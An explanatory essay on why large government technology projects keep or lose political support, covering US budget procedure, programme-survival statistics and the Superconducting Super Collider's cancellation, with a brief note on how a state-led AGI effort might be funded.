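# Why large government technology projects keep or lose political support, and what a state-led AGI effort would need

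## How a large government project is paid for, and how it can end

A megaproject is a public undertaking that costs billions of dollars and takes longer than one electoral term. Examples include the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; the Apollo Moon landings; ITER, a fusion reactor that an international partnership is building in France; and the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that Congress abandoned in 1993 after part of its tunnel had been dug. Much of the money in such projects can go to construction, even when the public remembers them as scientific achievements. The plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, which made the plutonium and enriched uranium, took about 80% of the Manhattan Project's spending. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, took 4%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan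 Project*.

Construction on that scale needs steady money for years, and a half-built plant is close to worthless. But Congress votes on most agency budgets every year, the whole House of Representatives faces election every two years, and the presidency can change hands every four. Political durability is a project's ability to keep its legal mandate and adequate money through those budgets and changes of government.

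"Political support" can mean different things. It may mean only that nobody cancelled the project. A project manager would probably also want money to arrive in the amounts and years that the construction plan assumed. The people who first argued for the project may care most about whether it finished with its original purpose, since a programme can outlive the reason for starting it. Projects often have one of these kinds of support without the others. A project can survive every vote and still run years late because it was short of money, or be completed as something its founders never asked for.

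### One project through the yearly cycle

Within a year, Congress ended NASA's Mars Sample Return and senators then proposed reviving it as part of something else. The project was meant to bring to Earth the rock samples that the Perseverance rover has been collecting on Mars, but its cost became the problem. *Mars Sample Return*, an unofficial tracker from Space Odyssey Hub, reports that an independent review board put the cost at up to $10.9 billion, with the samples arriving in the 2040s.

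An American project is supposed to start with an authorization, a law that creates a programme or permits spending on it but provides no money. Congress has no duty to fund what it authorizes, as Saturno and Lynch (2023) explain in *The Appropriations Process*, a guide from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's in-house research staff. If the law names a sum, that sum limits later funding but doesn't guarantee it. House and Senate rules presume that authorization comes first, but those are the chambers' own rules, and an agency may spend money that Congress appropriates for an unauthorized programme.

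The yearly part begins with the president's budget request, a proposal that Congress can change. It is due in early February for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October. For fiscal 2026, the White House asked Congress to end Mars Sample Return and cut NASA's science programme as a whole by 47%. *Save NASA Science 2025* (2025), a campaign page by The Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, describes the 47% cut in detail. Congress rejected that cut but agreed to end Mars Sample Return.

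After a budget request is submitted, the House and Senate Appropriations Committees write the spending bills. Each committee has 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one bill under its own spending ceiling. NASA shares a bill with the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation, so a spacecraft that goes over budget competes for money with prosecutors and weather forecasting as well as with other spacecraft. For fiscal 2026, House appropriators proposed $300 million for Mars Sample Return, Senate appropriators proposed no funding, and the final agreement provided none.

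An appropriation is the law that provides the money, normally for one fiscal year. Both chambers must pass the same text, and in the Senate a minority can force a preliminary vote that needs 60 votes to pass. According to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*, the package containing NASA's budget passed the House by 397 to 28 on 8 January 2026 and the Senate by 82 to 15 a week later. President Trump signed it on 23 January, nearly four months into the fiscal year it covered and after a 43-day government shutdown.

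Those lopsided votes are almost no evidence of support for Mars Sample Return. Legislators were voting on a package worth many times more than the project, and NASA's supporters had good reason to like it. The sentence that ended the project was in an accompanying report, where lawmakers wrote that the agreement "does not support the existing Mars Sample Return (MSR) program", as quoted in Live Science's *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead*. Saturno and Lynch note that such report language does not by itself bind an agency, though agencies tend to heed it. In this case NASA had little choice, because the project's budget was zero.

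Congress has passed all its regular spending bills before the fiscal year began only four times since fiscal 1977, most recently for fiscal 1997. It usually passes a continuing resolution instead, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, generally at the previous year's rate. By 1 September 2026 none of the 12 bills for fiscal 2027 had cleared Congress, and the House gave final approval to a stopgap lasting until 11 December. The stopgap held NASA's funding at $24.4 billion, compared with a request of $18.8 billion, according to *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that the most likely outcome was another stopgap running into February or March.

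A stopgap can temporarily protect a programme that the White House wants to shrink, but it usually harms a construction project. Construction spending is supposed to climb steeply in the early years, so funding at last year's rate amounts to a cut against the plan. Most continuing resolutions also forbid agencies to start anything new. Delay can also raise prices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes one small defence contract that was delayed because stopgap funding was limited. Its quoted price rose from $579,000 to $1,445,000 by the time a full appropriation arrived.

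Mars Sample Return reappeared in November 2026 in a Senate subcommittee's report on the fiscal 2027 bill. The report backed the mission to the extent that it demonstrates technology for sending people to Mars, as well as returning samples for science. The subcommittee told NASA to fold the mission into the Moon-to-Mars programme as "a proving ground for human exploration" (quoted in Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). If that text becomes law, a change in its main justification will have revived the project.

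### Other ways to lose the money

The simplest way to end a project is to give it no money in the next spending bill. Congress can also take back money it has already granted, which is called a rescission, and the president can propose one. To do so, the president sends Congress a message and may withhold the money for 45 days of continuous session while legislators consider it, according to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, an explainer on the 1974 law of that name. An impoundment is any withholding or delay of enacted funds by the executive branch. A president may defer spending for a few narrow reasons, such as savings from greater efficiency, but never past the end of the fiscal year.

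In both 2025 and 2026, the White House used the 45 days to try to cancel money without a vote in Congress, a manoeuvre called a "pocket rescission". On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, President Trump proposed cancelling $810 million for health, education and other programmes. The House was away until after the elections, so the money would expire before Congress could respond. GAO's decision of 29 September, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, found this unlawful and concluded that a president must release the money unless Congress completes a bill rescinding it. The White House replies that the act does not expressly prohibit the manoeuvre, and its budget director dismissed GAO as partisan, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). In 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration cancel more than $4 billion of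 foreign aid in a similar way, in a brief order that did not settle whether the method was legal.

Neither episode involved a megaproject, and the sums were small by federal standards. But project managers used to assume that money in an enacted appropriation would eventually arrive, and both episodes weaken that assumption. Funds about to expire are the most exposed. Congress can make an appropriation available for several years, or until the agency has spent it, which makes the money harder to block by delay.

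Underfunding a project is slower than canceling it and attracts less attention. The government provides only part of the requested money, without anyone voting to end the project. The schedule then slips, the total cost rises, and the higher total becomes an argument against the project in the next budget.

### Paying by the year or paying at the start

How much a year of low appropriations harms a project depends on how Congress funded its construction. Under full funding, Congress grants the whole estimated cost when it decides to go ahead. Under incremental funding, it grants only part of the cost, usually one year's worth, which buys nothing usable on its own. GAO's *Budget Issues* (2001), a review of about 700 federal capital projects, allows for a middle course in which Congress fully funds one stage at a time, provided each stage is worth having even if no more money follows. A completed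 design that establishes the cost and risk of the next stage would count, but half a tunnel would not.

Incremental funding was the norm outside the military. The civilian projects in the review had a combined estimated cost of $175.6 billion. Incrementally funded projects made up $154.7 billion of that, and they still needed $76.2 billion after fiscal 2000. The Defense Department has followed a full-funding rule for procurement since the 1950s, with exceptions for certain Navy ships, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Procurement*.

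Funding a project in increments is attractive because the first bill is low. GAO examined what would happen if the Navy spread the cost of each new ship over three years while buying the same ships. The first year would be much cheaper, but in each of the following five years, between 50% and 74% of the available money would go to ships begun earlier, leaving less to start new work or cover overruns. Pentagon and White House budget officials told GAO that increments also tempt sponsors to "low ball" the opening estimate, since nobody has to find the full sum at once. Those officials were defending the full-funding rule, which they already favoured, and GAO points out that fully funded ships overrun too.

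An Energy Department project in the same review expected $155 million in the first three years of a five-year build and received about 60% of that, a shortfall of roughly $62 million. Security, utilities and some contractor costs continued every month whether or not the work advanced. Construction took three years longer than planned, and the total cost rose by $77 million, from $236 million to $313 million. Agency officials had an interest in blaming the funding delay, as they did, but two other projects that received 40% and 43% of their planned early money also finished over budget and years late.

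Full funding makes a project more durable but gives later Congresses less control over it. If a project is funded yearly, Congress must approve new money each year, and a deadlock can leave the project without it. Once a project has all its money, opponents have to pass a law to take the money back, so deadlock keeps the project funded. GAO, which favours full funding, sees a loss of control in incremental funding too, because it can leave a future Congress to choose between an unusable asset and years of payments for something it no longer wants.

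GAO makes one exception, for high-technology projects such as space exploration equipment. Their costs are too uncertain to fix at the start, and the knowledge gained has value even if funding stops. The largest science projects only partly fit this exception, because they involve both construction and experiment.

### How big the largest American efforts were

Proposals for new megaprojects routinely cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report, compares both on a common scale with the energy research that the federal government began funding heavily after the 1973 oil embargo. The dollar figures below are in 2008 prices.

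| Programme | Fiscal years | Total | Average per year | Peak share of federal outlays | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | 5 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | 14 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | 35 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Of the three programs, energy research cost the most in total but was the lightest burden in any one year. At its peak from 1975 to 1980, it averaged $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for its weaker reputation. Stine instead points to differences in the programs' goals and customers. The government pursued the bomb and the Moon landing in response to perceived threats. Each had a single concrete goal, and the government itself was the customer. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted,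 and its products had to sell in a private market. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because it rests on only three cases, two of them famous successes.

Stine also found that in all three programmes funding rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. A fall in spending can mean that a project was finished or that it was abandoned, because any construction budget drops as the work nears completion. The Manhattan Project wound down after it produced the bomb. Energy research shrank through the 1980s as oil prices fell, with its aims largely unmet. Apollo's funding peaked in fiscal 1966, three years before anyone walked on the Moon.

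Other published figures put Apollo's peak as high as 0.8% of GDP, double Stine's number. Part of the gap arises because Stine counts only Apollo, at $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, or 0.4% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $750 billion. On the same figures, all of NASA received $4.5 billion that year, or 0.6%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the difference between budget authority, which is permission to commit money, and outlays, which are the payments the Treasury later makes. White House historical tables show NASA outlays of about $5.9 billion in fiscal 1966, or 0.8% of GDP, and some of that money presumably settled commitments from earlier years. Two people who call a proposal "Apollo-sized" can therefore mean amounts that differ by a factor of two.

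### What a state-led AGI effort means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the work of building them. In the United States, private companies do and pay for most of that work. A state-led AGI effort is a programme in which a government owns, commands or mainly directs frontier AI development. The budget cycle's influence on such an effort would depend on which form of control the government chose. A state that built its own data centres and hired its own researchers would need very large appropriations. In principle, it could fund the buildings in full at the start and the research year by year, since the research is closer to GAO's high-technology exception. A state that steered private laboratories by legal order might need far less from the Appropriations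 Committees. One legal tool for this is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority and direct industrial supply for national defence. An effort built on such orders would depend more on the courts, the companies and whoever next held the presidency.

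## Why support tends to fade: models and statistics of programme survival

*The Technology Pork Barrel*, by the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll and colleagues (1991), is one of the best-known accounts of why governments manage long technology projects badly. It traces the histories of six federal programmes: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor (which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses), solar cells and synthetic fuels. Cohen told the journalist Anne Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, that only the satellites had benefits that justified their costs. She also counted solar cells as a technical success, although the industry was still small in 1991.

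Cohen called the other four programmes failures because the government did not rearrange them after getting disappointing results. Her objection was not that they lost money. A research programme produces information about whether something will work, and a disappointing answer can be worth having.

The book argues that political institutions introduce "predictable systematic biases" into research programmes, so that government projects tend to cost more and deliver less than planned. *Publicly funded demonstrations* (Nemet, 2023) quotes the passage as the book's central claim.

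### Late benefits and early jobs

Timing is one source of bias, because a technology project's costs start at once while its benefits may arrive after the legislators who voted for it have left office. Suppose a House member has a 90% chance of winning each election. The chance of still holding the seat after six more elections, or 12 years, is 0.9^6, about 53%. Even a safe incumbent therefore has reason to discount a reactor that will open in 12 years, since a successor may well hold the seat by then. The problem that justified the project may also have become less urgent. In her interview with Michaud, Cohen gave the example of alternative energy after oil prices fell.

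Large technology projects create jobs well before they deliver results. A project at the research stage employs a modest number of specialists, and few voters notice if it ends. Once construction begins, money goes to builders and suppliers in many districts, whether or not the technology will eventually work. Cohen and Noll argue, as summarised in the Cato Institute's *R&D Boondoggle*, that politicians therefore have an incentive to treat technology programmes like other spending, as a way to reward constituents.

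This gives politicians a reason to start building before the research is ready. Cohen thought the government had probably moved too fast on both the space shuttle and the type of nuclear reactor now in common use. Scientists adapt to the same incentive. She said they see that small projects rarely last, and that the way to get stable funding is to make a project so big that it becomes "a monster in its own right". Projects that large can then take money from other work. NASA, for example, paid for the shuttle's cost overruns partly with money from space science.

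Problems also come to light slowly. The Cato Institute points out that a programme's supporters may be reluctant to allow many individual failures, because opponents will cite them as proof that the whole programme has failed. But a research programme that can't tolerate visible failures will have trouble finding out what doesn't work.

Six case histories are weak evidence for a general law, and the satellites succeeded under the same Congress and election calendar as the failures. A political bias also doesn't prove that private companies would do better. *The Valley of Death, the Technology Pork Barrel, and Public Support* sets Cohen and Noll's argument against the opposite problem, that private firms have weak incentives to pay for large first-of-a-kind plants. Nemet's related work codes 511 such demonstration projects, in fields from nuclear power to cement, to find out which kinds of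 public support work best, which is a more useful question than whether governments should stay out altogether.

### The decision to continue

A simple rule shows how these incentives can keep a poor project alive. A legislature continues a project when

*pV* + *K* > *C*

Here *V* is the value of the finished project to the people voting, *p* is the chance it will succeed, *C* is the remaining cost, and *K* is the political damage that stopping would cause from lost jobs, broken contracts and embarrassed sponsors.

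Suppose a finished project would be worth $10 billion, has a 50% chance of working and needs another $6 billion. Its expected value is $5 billion, less than the remaining cost, so on the merits the legislature should stop. But if avoiding the political trouble of stopping is worth $2 billion to legislators, the value of continuing rises to $7 billion and they continue.

Money already spent does not appear in the rule, because another $6 billion buys the same chance of the same result whether the government has spent $1 billion or $8 billion. But past spending raises *K*, because it has created jobs that people could lose and commitments that politicians must explain.

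The best time to stop a bad project is early, when *C* is large and *K* is small, but that is also when legislators know least about *p*. As construction proceeds, *C* should fall while *K* rises, so a project can keep passing the test even as its prospects get worse. The government kept trying to build the Clinch River breeder reactor for about eight years after the commercial case for it had collapsed.

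Finishing a doubtful project is sometimes sensible, though. If the project in the example needs only $1 billion more, any chance of success above 10% justifies continuing, even if stopping would do no political damage. A project is in danger when its remaining cost does not fall. If each new estimate adds as much as the government spent during the year, the project gets no cheaper to finish.

Uncertainty is another reason to delay closing a programme. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) models a politician who has created an agency without knowing how often it will bungle its work or defy her wishes. She learns mainly from rare events such as scandals and accidents. Because closing the agency is practically irreversible, waiting for more evidence has value. She should close it only when the expected harm exceeds the direct cost of closure plus the value of waiting.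 The value of waiting would add a term to the left side of the continuation rule. A project with an important test due next year has a reasonable claim to one more budget, and its managers can often repeat the argument by pointing to another important test.

### Surviving twelve budgets

A long project has to win this decision repeatedly. Let *h* be the annual termination risk, the chance that a project alive at the start of a year is ended during it. If the risk is the same every year and each year's outcome is independent of the last, the chance of surviving *n* budgets is

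*S*(*n*) = (1 − *h*)ⁿ

A project that is likely to survive each budget can still be unlikely to survive all of them. Over 12 annual budgets, its chance of survival is about 69% if *h*, the yearly risk of cancellation, is 3%, 54% if it is 5%, and 28% if it is 10%. For a 90% chance, *h* must stay below 0.9%.

Real votes are not independent. Elections come less often than budgets, so a project that has just won a vote will often face the same people at the next one. Outside events also affect more than one budget. Noll observes that major shifts in national security priorities have affected federal research spending for a decade or more. Perceived new threats, as in the Cold War, have generally raised research budgets, while heavy involvement in a war, such as Vietnam, has reduced them. One bad year can also cause the next, through the cycle of underfunding, delay and rising cost.

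The risk of cancellation therefore tends to be concentrated in particular years. A project that faces a 1% risk in eleven annual budgets and a 40% risk in one has a 54% chance of surviving all twelve, the same as a project that faces a 5% risk every year. But the first project's sponsors should worry mainly about one year, perhaps the one after a change of government.

Averages also hide differences between projects. Suppose half of a group face a 2% annual risk of cancellation and the other half face 18%. The average at the start is 10%, yet 44% of the group would survive 12 annual budgets, compared with 28% if every project faced a 10% risk. The difference arises because high-risk projects tend to be cancelled early, which lowers the average risk among those that remain.

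### How often agencies and programmes end

For a long time, scholars of American government thought that agencies almost never died. The political scientist Theodore Lowi argued that an agency's resources favour its survival, and that the longer it lasts, the more likely it is to survive. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study, *Are Government Agencies Immortal?*, seemed to support this view. Kaufman looked at 421 agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had ended.

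Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman's sample left out the most relevant cases. An agency that Congress created in 1930 and closed in 1950 would appear in neither his 1923 list nor his 1973 list. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be more durable than independent ones.

Lewis instead followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 were gone by the end of 1997. Lewis's article gives this share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure printed in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The data cover 6,550 agency-years, so the annual risk of ending was about 3.8%. At that constant rate, an agency would have a 63% chance of surviving 12 budgets under the survival formula.

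Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it changed its name, location and function, even when some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new board took over its remaining duties. Many of these terminations were closer to reorganizations, so 59% probably overstates how often the government stopped doing something.

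Lewis then used a survival model, which estimates how different conditions raise or lower the annual risk. Several of the results bear on political durability:

| Condition | Estimated effect on an agency's annual risk of ending |
|---|---|
| President from a different party than the one in office at its creation | About 67% higher |
| Same party controls the presidency and Congress | About twice as high as under divided government |
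| Change from unified control by one party to unified control by the other | More than three times as high |
| Congress created the agency by law, rather than the executive by order | About half as high |

War also raised the risk, by roughly two and a half times, because presidents reorganize the government to fight. By these figures, an agency is safest when it is backed by law and the government is divided, because deadlock protects it, as it protects a project that is already fully funded.

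Carpenter and Lewis returned to the same data after removing temporary agencies and correcting some entries, which left 398 agencies and 227 endings. They found that an agency's risk of ending starts low, rises and then declines with age, as their model of a politician waiting for evidence implies. Lowi's argument implies that the risk should be highest at birth and fall steadily. The timing of the peak is uncertain. It comes at about five years in the raw data and at 12 in their preferred estimate. The later decline could mean that agencies grow stronger with age, or it could come from the early loss of fragile ones.

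They also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was high, contrary to the common belief that programmes are more likely to end in hard times. They attribute this to the short-run cost of closing an agency, which includes severance pay, moving its duties elsewhere and buying off its defenders. The finding is somewhat fragile, because the effect shrank when they accounted for the number of new agencies created each year, and in one of the three models it was no longer statistically significant.

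Individual programmes are closer to megaprojects than whole agencies are. "After Enactment" (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Cuts, alterations and eliminations were common, and became more so when control of Congress changed parties, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Eliminations jumped in 1981, Ronald Reagan's first year as president. Howell explained the pattern by saying that "Congress confronts lots of programs not of their own design."

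In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik summarized the study's estimate as a 4% to 5% annual chance that a programme will change substantially or die during its first ten years. At that rate, between 60% and 66% of programmes would get through the decade intact. Patashnik thinks people believe programmes are immortal because they look at survivors such as Social Security and the interstate highways, and have forgotten the ones that disappeared. A megaproject may still be under construction throughout this first decade, when the danger is greatest, with nothing finished to justify the spending.

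### Programmes that create their own defenders

Some programmes do grow safer with age, and the usual explanation is policy feedback. *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (Haselswerdt, 2014) describes this as the way a programme can alter the politics around it after it becomes law. People who receive a benefit would notice its loss, so they organize to keep it. American science funding works partly like this. Congress sets each agency's budget, but *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems* points out that scientists who depend on the grants have great influence over who receives them. That influence puts them in a position to defend the system they depend on.

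Policies do not automatically build their own support. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik argued that a reform lasts when it breaks up the coalition that opposed it and leads people to make investments they would lose if it were reversed. Airline deregulation met both conditions. Carriers rebuilt their businesses around open competition, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes, closed in 1985. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks but created no comparable group of defenders, and Congress gradually added new breaks. Patashnik's *Countermobilization* (2023) examines policies that instead provoke their opponents to organize.

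The bargains needed to pass a law can weaken it later. Scheffler (2024) calls these "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" in a study of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The law survived, but Congress and the courts have repealed or cut back several of its most important provisions. Some of these had never taken effect, so they had no beneficiaries to defend them. A low initial cost estimate for a megaproject is a similar bargain, because opponents can attack the overrun in later votes.

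A research programme can lose support even when its projects succeed. In *Privatizing Public Research*, Cohen and Noll (1995) examined early-1990s programmes that funded commercial research in the name of international competitiveness. The end of the Cold War had weakened the older national security argument, and federal research spending had been falling in real terms since 1987. They expected the new coalition behind these programmes to be fragile because some projects would fail, and those that succeeded would harm companies with rival products, giving them a reason to lobby against the programme.

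Contractors and workers have a reason to defend a project while it is being built, but that reason may end when the construction does. The people who will use the finished machine have received nothing yet. The clean-energy tax credits that Congress passed in 2022 and cut back in 2025 are a recent test of whether early jobs and factories are enough to protect a policy.

### From ordinary programmes to megaprojects

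It would be a mistake to apply an annual risk of 4% or 5% to a particular megaproject. Lewis left research institutions and multinational bodies out of the sample, which excludes both NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and anything organized like ITER. The sample also tracks agencies rather than the projects inside them, so NASA counts as surviving whatever Congress does to Mars Sample Return.

Most agencies in the data were also small by comparison, and 38% did not have their own line in the federal budget. Lewis expected larger agencies to be harder to close, but having a separate budget line, his measure of size, made little measurable difference. This is weak evidence either way, because a budget line does not distinguish a small bureau from a project that costs billions.

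Agencies and construction projects also end differently. Another office can take over an agency's duties, but it can do little with a half-built tunnel. And unlike an agency, a construction project is supposed to end when the work is done. A statistician who counted every closure as a failure would wrongly include Apollo, which landed people on the Moon six times.

Collecting data only on megaprojects would solve some of these problems, but there are too few megaprojects for precise estimates. Suppose a researcher found five cancellations in 120 project-years of records, an annual risk of about 4.2%. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 1.4% to 9.5%. A project's chance of surviving 12 annual budgets would be 85% at the low end of that range and 30% at the high end.

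## Rising costs and divided experts: the Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator designed to speed up protons and smash them together so that physicists could study the debris. Two beams would have run in opposite directions around a 54-mile tunnel, each with about 20 times the energy of a beam at Fermilab, the main American accelerator laboratory. Physicists especially wanted to look for the Higgs boson, a particle that their theory needed to explain why other particles have mass.

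The Superconducting Super Collider grew out of the cancellation of Isabelle, an accelerator under construction on Long Island that was having trouble with its magnets. In 1983 CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, discovered particles that American physicists had hoped to find with Isabelle. President Reagan's science adviser told the Energy Department's panel of physicists that he would support a machine costing about ten times as much if they recommended cancelling Isabelle. The panel agreed, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). Reagan approved the new collider in January 1987.

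Supporters said the collider would restore American leadership in physics and promised practical benefits, from cancer treatment to magnetically levitated trains. It would also bring thousands of jobs to wherever the government built it, and 25 states proposed 43 sites. In November 1988 the Energy Department chose Waxahachie, a small town south of Dallas. A National Academy of Sciences committee had rated the site outstanding on every major criterion. But the announcement came in the week that George Bush, who called Texas home, won the presidency, and Texas had offered $1 billion towards the project, though Congress had told the department to ignore such offers.

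### How the price doubled

Reagan approved an estimate of $4.4 billion in 1988 prices, or $5.3 billion once the department allowed for inflation during construction. Many accounts compare the $4.4 billion with later figures that include inflation, which exaggerates the growth in cost. With inflation included throughout, the official estimate rose from $5.3 billion in 1987 to $5.9 billion in 1989 and $8.25 billion in January 1991. In 1993, Congress's auditors put the cost at just over $11 billion.

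Most of the increase between 1989 and 1991 came from a redesign. The new laboratory in Texas decided that the four-centimetre bore in the thousands of superconducting magnets, through which the beams would pass, had to be wider. It also doubled the energy of the last booster, a smaller accelerator that feeds protons into the main ring. These changes would have made it easier to start up the machine and reach its full energy, but they added about $2 billion, according to a review in Physics Today (2016) of *Tunnel Visions*, a history of the project by Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb. *Super Boondoggle* (Jeffreys, 1992), a brief against the project, reports that the laboratory admitted the original design could not have performed as promised without significant changes. If so, the $5.3 billion estimate was too low from the start for the machine that Reagan approved.

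The next increase had different causes. The GAO testimony *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (Rezendes, 1993) started with the department's $8.25 billion estimate and added $1.2 billion of known costs that the department had left out, such as part of the cost of the particle detectors. President Clinton's first budget added another $1.6 billion or more by lowering yearly spending and stretching construction by three years. Neither increase was an overrun on work already under way, but Rezendes also found signs of real overruns. The contractor's documents listed up to $2 billion in possible increases, of which officials thought at least $600 million likely.

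The laboratory also calculated that it could never finish the collider under the existing plan if federal funding stayed at or below $550 million a year. Overheads and inflation would consume most of the money after 2000.

A low first estimate makes a project easier to approve, but sponsors then treat it as a promise. When a detailed design later reveals more of the true cost, opponents can present each revision as proof of bad management, even when it reflects better engineering. In 1989 a senior Energy Department official said that the government would either build the collider for $5.9 billion or was "not going to build it at all", as quoted in the American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993). Little more than a year later the official estimate was $8.25 billion.

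In February 1993 GAO published *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule*, a title that opponents could quote against the project. But that September, according to AIP's *DOE Committee Reviews SSC Cost and Schedule* (1993), an Energy Department review committee found that the completed work was worth what the department had spent and that the project had met all its top-level milestones, though it saw significant risks in the remaining work. The House voted to end the project less than six weeks later.

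### From 330 votes to 143

The table shows the main votes on whether to keep paying for the collider. Most of the tallies come from Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls.

| Date | Chamber | Votes to keep the money | Votes to cut or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | House | 330 | 93 |
| 1991 | House | 251 | 165 |
| July 1991 | Senate | 62 | 37 |
| June 1992 | House | 181 | 232 |
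| August 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 |
| June 1993 | House | 150 | 280 |
| September 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 |
| October 1993 | House | 143 | 282 |

The 1989 majority depended partly on trades. The chairman of the House science committee, Robert Roe of New Jersey, threatened to oppose the collider unless a fusion laboratory at Princeton kept some of the money it was about to lose. Texan members arranged an amendment that moved $25.3 million to fusion research, and Roe then gave a passionate speech for the collider, as Physics Today's *At Last, Congress Agrees to Build SSC After Texas-Type Wheeling and Dealing* (1989) recounts.

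In 1992 the House voted to end the project, but the Senate rescued it, and the House then passed a final spending bill that included the money. The collider's chief defender in the Senate was J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, where General Dynamics planned a magnet factory. Johnston won again in the Senate in September 1993, but this time House opponents forced a separate vote when the final bill came back, and the House told its negotiators to end the project. On 21 October the House and Senate negotiators agreed to end it. The $640 million meant for that year's construction went to closing the site. By then the federal government had spent about $1.6 billion and Texas about $400 million, and workers had dug almost 15 miles of tunnel.

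In *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992), GAO told Congress in April that funding was more likely to continue as the investment grew, even if costs rose and other countries did not help. But the House voted to end the project two months later.

The continuation rule, *pV* + *K* > *C*, helps explain why GAO was wrong. GAO in effect predicted that *K*, the political damage from stopping, would rise as construction advanced. But *C*, the remaining cost, rose too. It was at most $5.9 billion in 1989. By late 1993, $2 billion of an expected $11 billion had been spent, leaving $9 billion, which was about twice the original $4.4 billion total, or 1.7 times that total with inflation included. A legislator who put the expected scientific value, *pV*, at $7 billion would have had reason enough to go ahead in 1989, but in 1993 would have continued only if avoiding the political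 damage was worth more than $2 billion.

The collider probably wasn't worth that much to most members of Congress. The laboratory cited some 20,000 orders in 46 states, worth nearly $800 million in all, but they averaged only about $40,000 each, and most of the large contracts went to five states. The space station, which survived in the House the same summer, supported more jobs in more places.

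### Which explanations fit the votes

The House voted on the collider so often that we can test some explanations for its cancellation. The two most useful votes are those of 1991 and June 1992. A majority of 86 for the collider became a majority of 51 against it, although the official cost estimate was $8.25 billion both times and no general election took place between the votes. A new estimate or a new set of members therefore can't explain the change.

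The Soviet Union dissolved between those votes, and the American recession deepened. Kevles argues in *Good-bye to the SSC* that politicians had funded physicists generously for decades because they linked physics with national security, and that the collider lost this protection when the Cold War ended. One Republican senator said he would have kept funding it if the country still faced a scientific rival like the Soviet Union. Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, also emphasises the end of the Cold War, along with the pressure to cut deficits.

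The timing supports this explanation, but deficit politics was about what to cut as well as how much to spend. A larger share of liberals than conservatives voted against the collider in 1993, and many opponents objected to paying for it while Congress cut social programmes.

The collider would have lost the October 1993 House vote even without the members first elected in November 1992, whom Johnston and others blamed for its defeat. Many of these new members had promised to cut spending, and 81 of the 113 who voted opposed the collider. But Kevles points out that the returning members opposed it too, by 200 to 111.

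Management was poor. James Watkins, the energy secretary under Bush and a retired admiral, distrusted academic scientists as managers and brought in people from the defence and construction industries. The project had four layers of management that communicated badly. It never had a fully working system for tracking costs against the plan, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Summary Audit Report on Lessons Learned from the Superconducting Super Collider Project* (1996). One set of reports showed construction $47.6 million over budget, and a month later the contractor had changed the baseline so that the overrun disappeared.

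These failures probably made the final defeat larger, but the House had already turned against the project eight months before GAO's most damaging report. Thomas Kirk, a former deputy director of the laboratory, also blamed its management. But he told a panel reported by Raddick that other large physics projects had doubled in cost and still found the money to finish. By his account, the rising estimate was not enough to end the project. *Tunnel Visions* instead treats the rising cost as probably the most fatal of five main causes, which also include management, according to Robinson (2015), in *The great high-energy write-off*.

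#### Foreign partners and dissenting physicists

The Energy Department counted on about $1.7 billion from abroad for the collider but had received about $15 million by the end of 1992. Reagan had presented the collider as a way to beat other countries in physics, which gave them little reason to pay for it. Herwig Schopper, a former head of CERN, recalls in *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015) that when European and Japanese representatives asked whether they could still discuss the design, the leader of the American delegation replied that the president had decided, and "you join or leave it". Europeans were also saving their money for a new accelerator at CERN. Washington expected $25 million from Canada, which was more than Canada's annual budget for the field.

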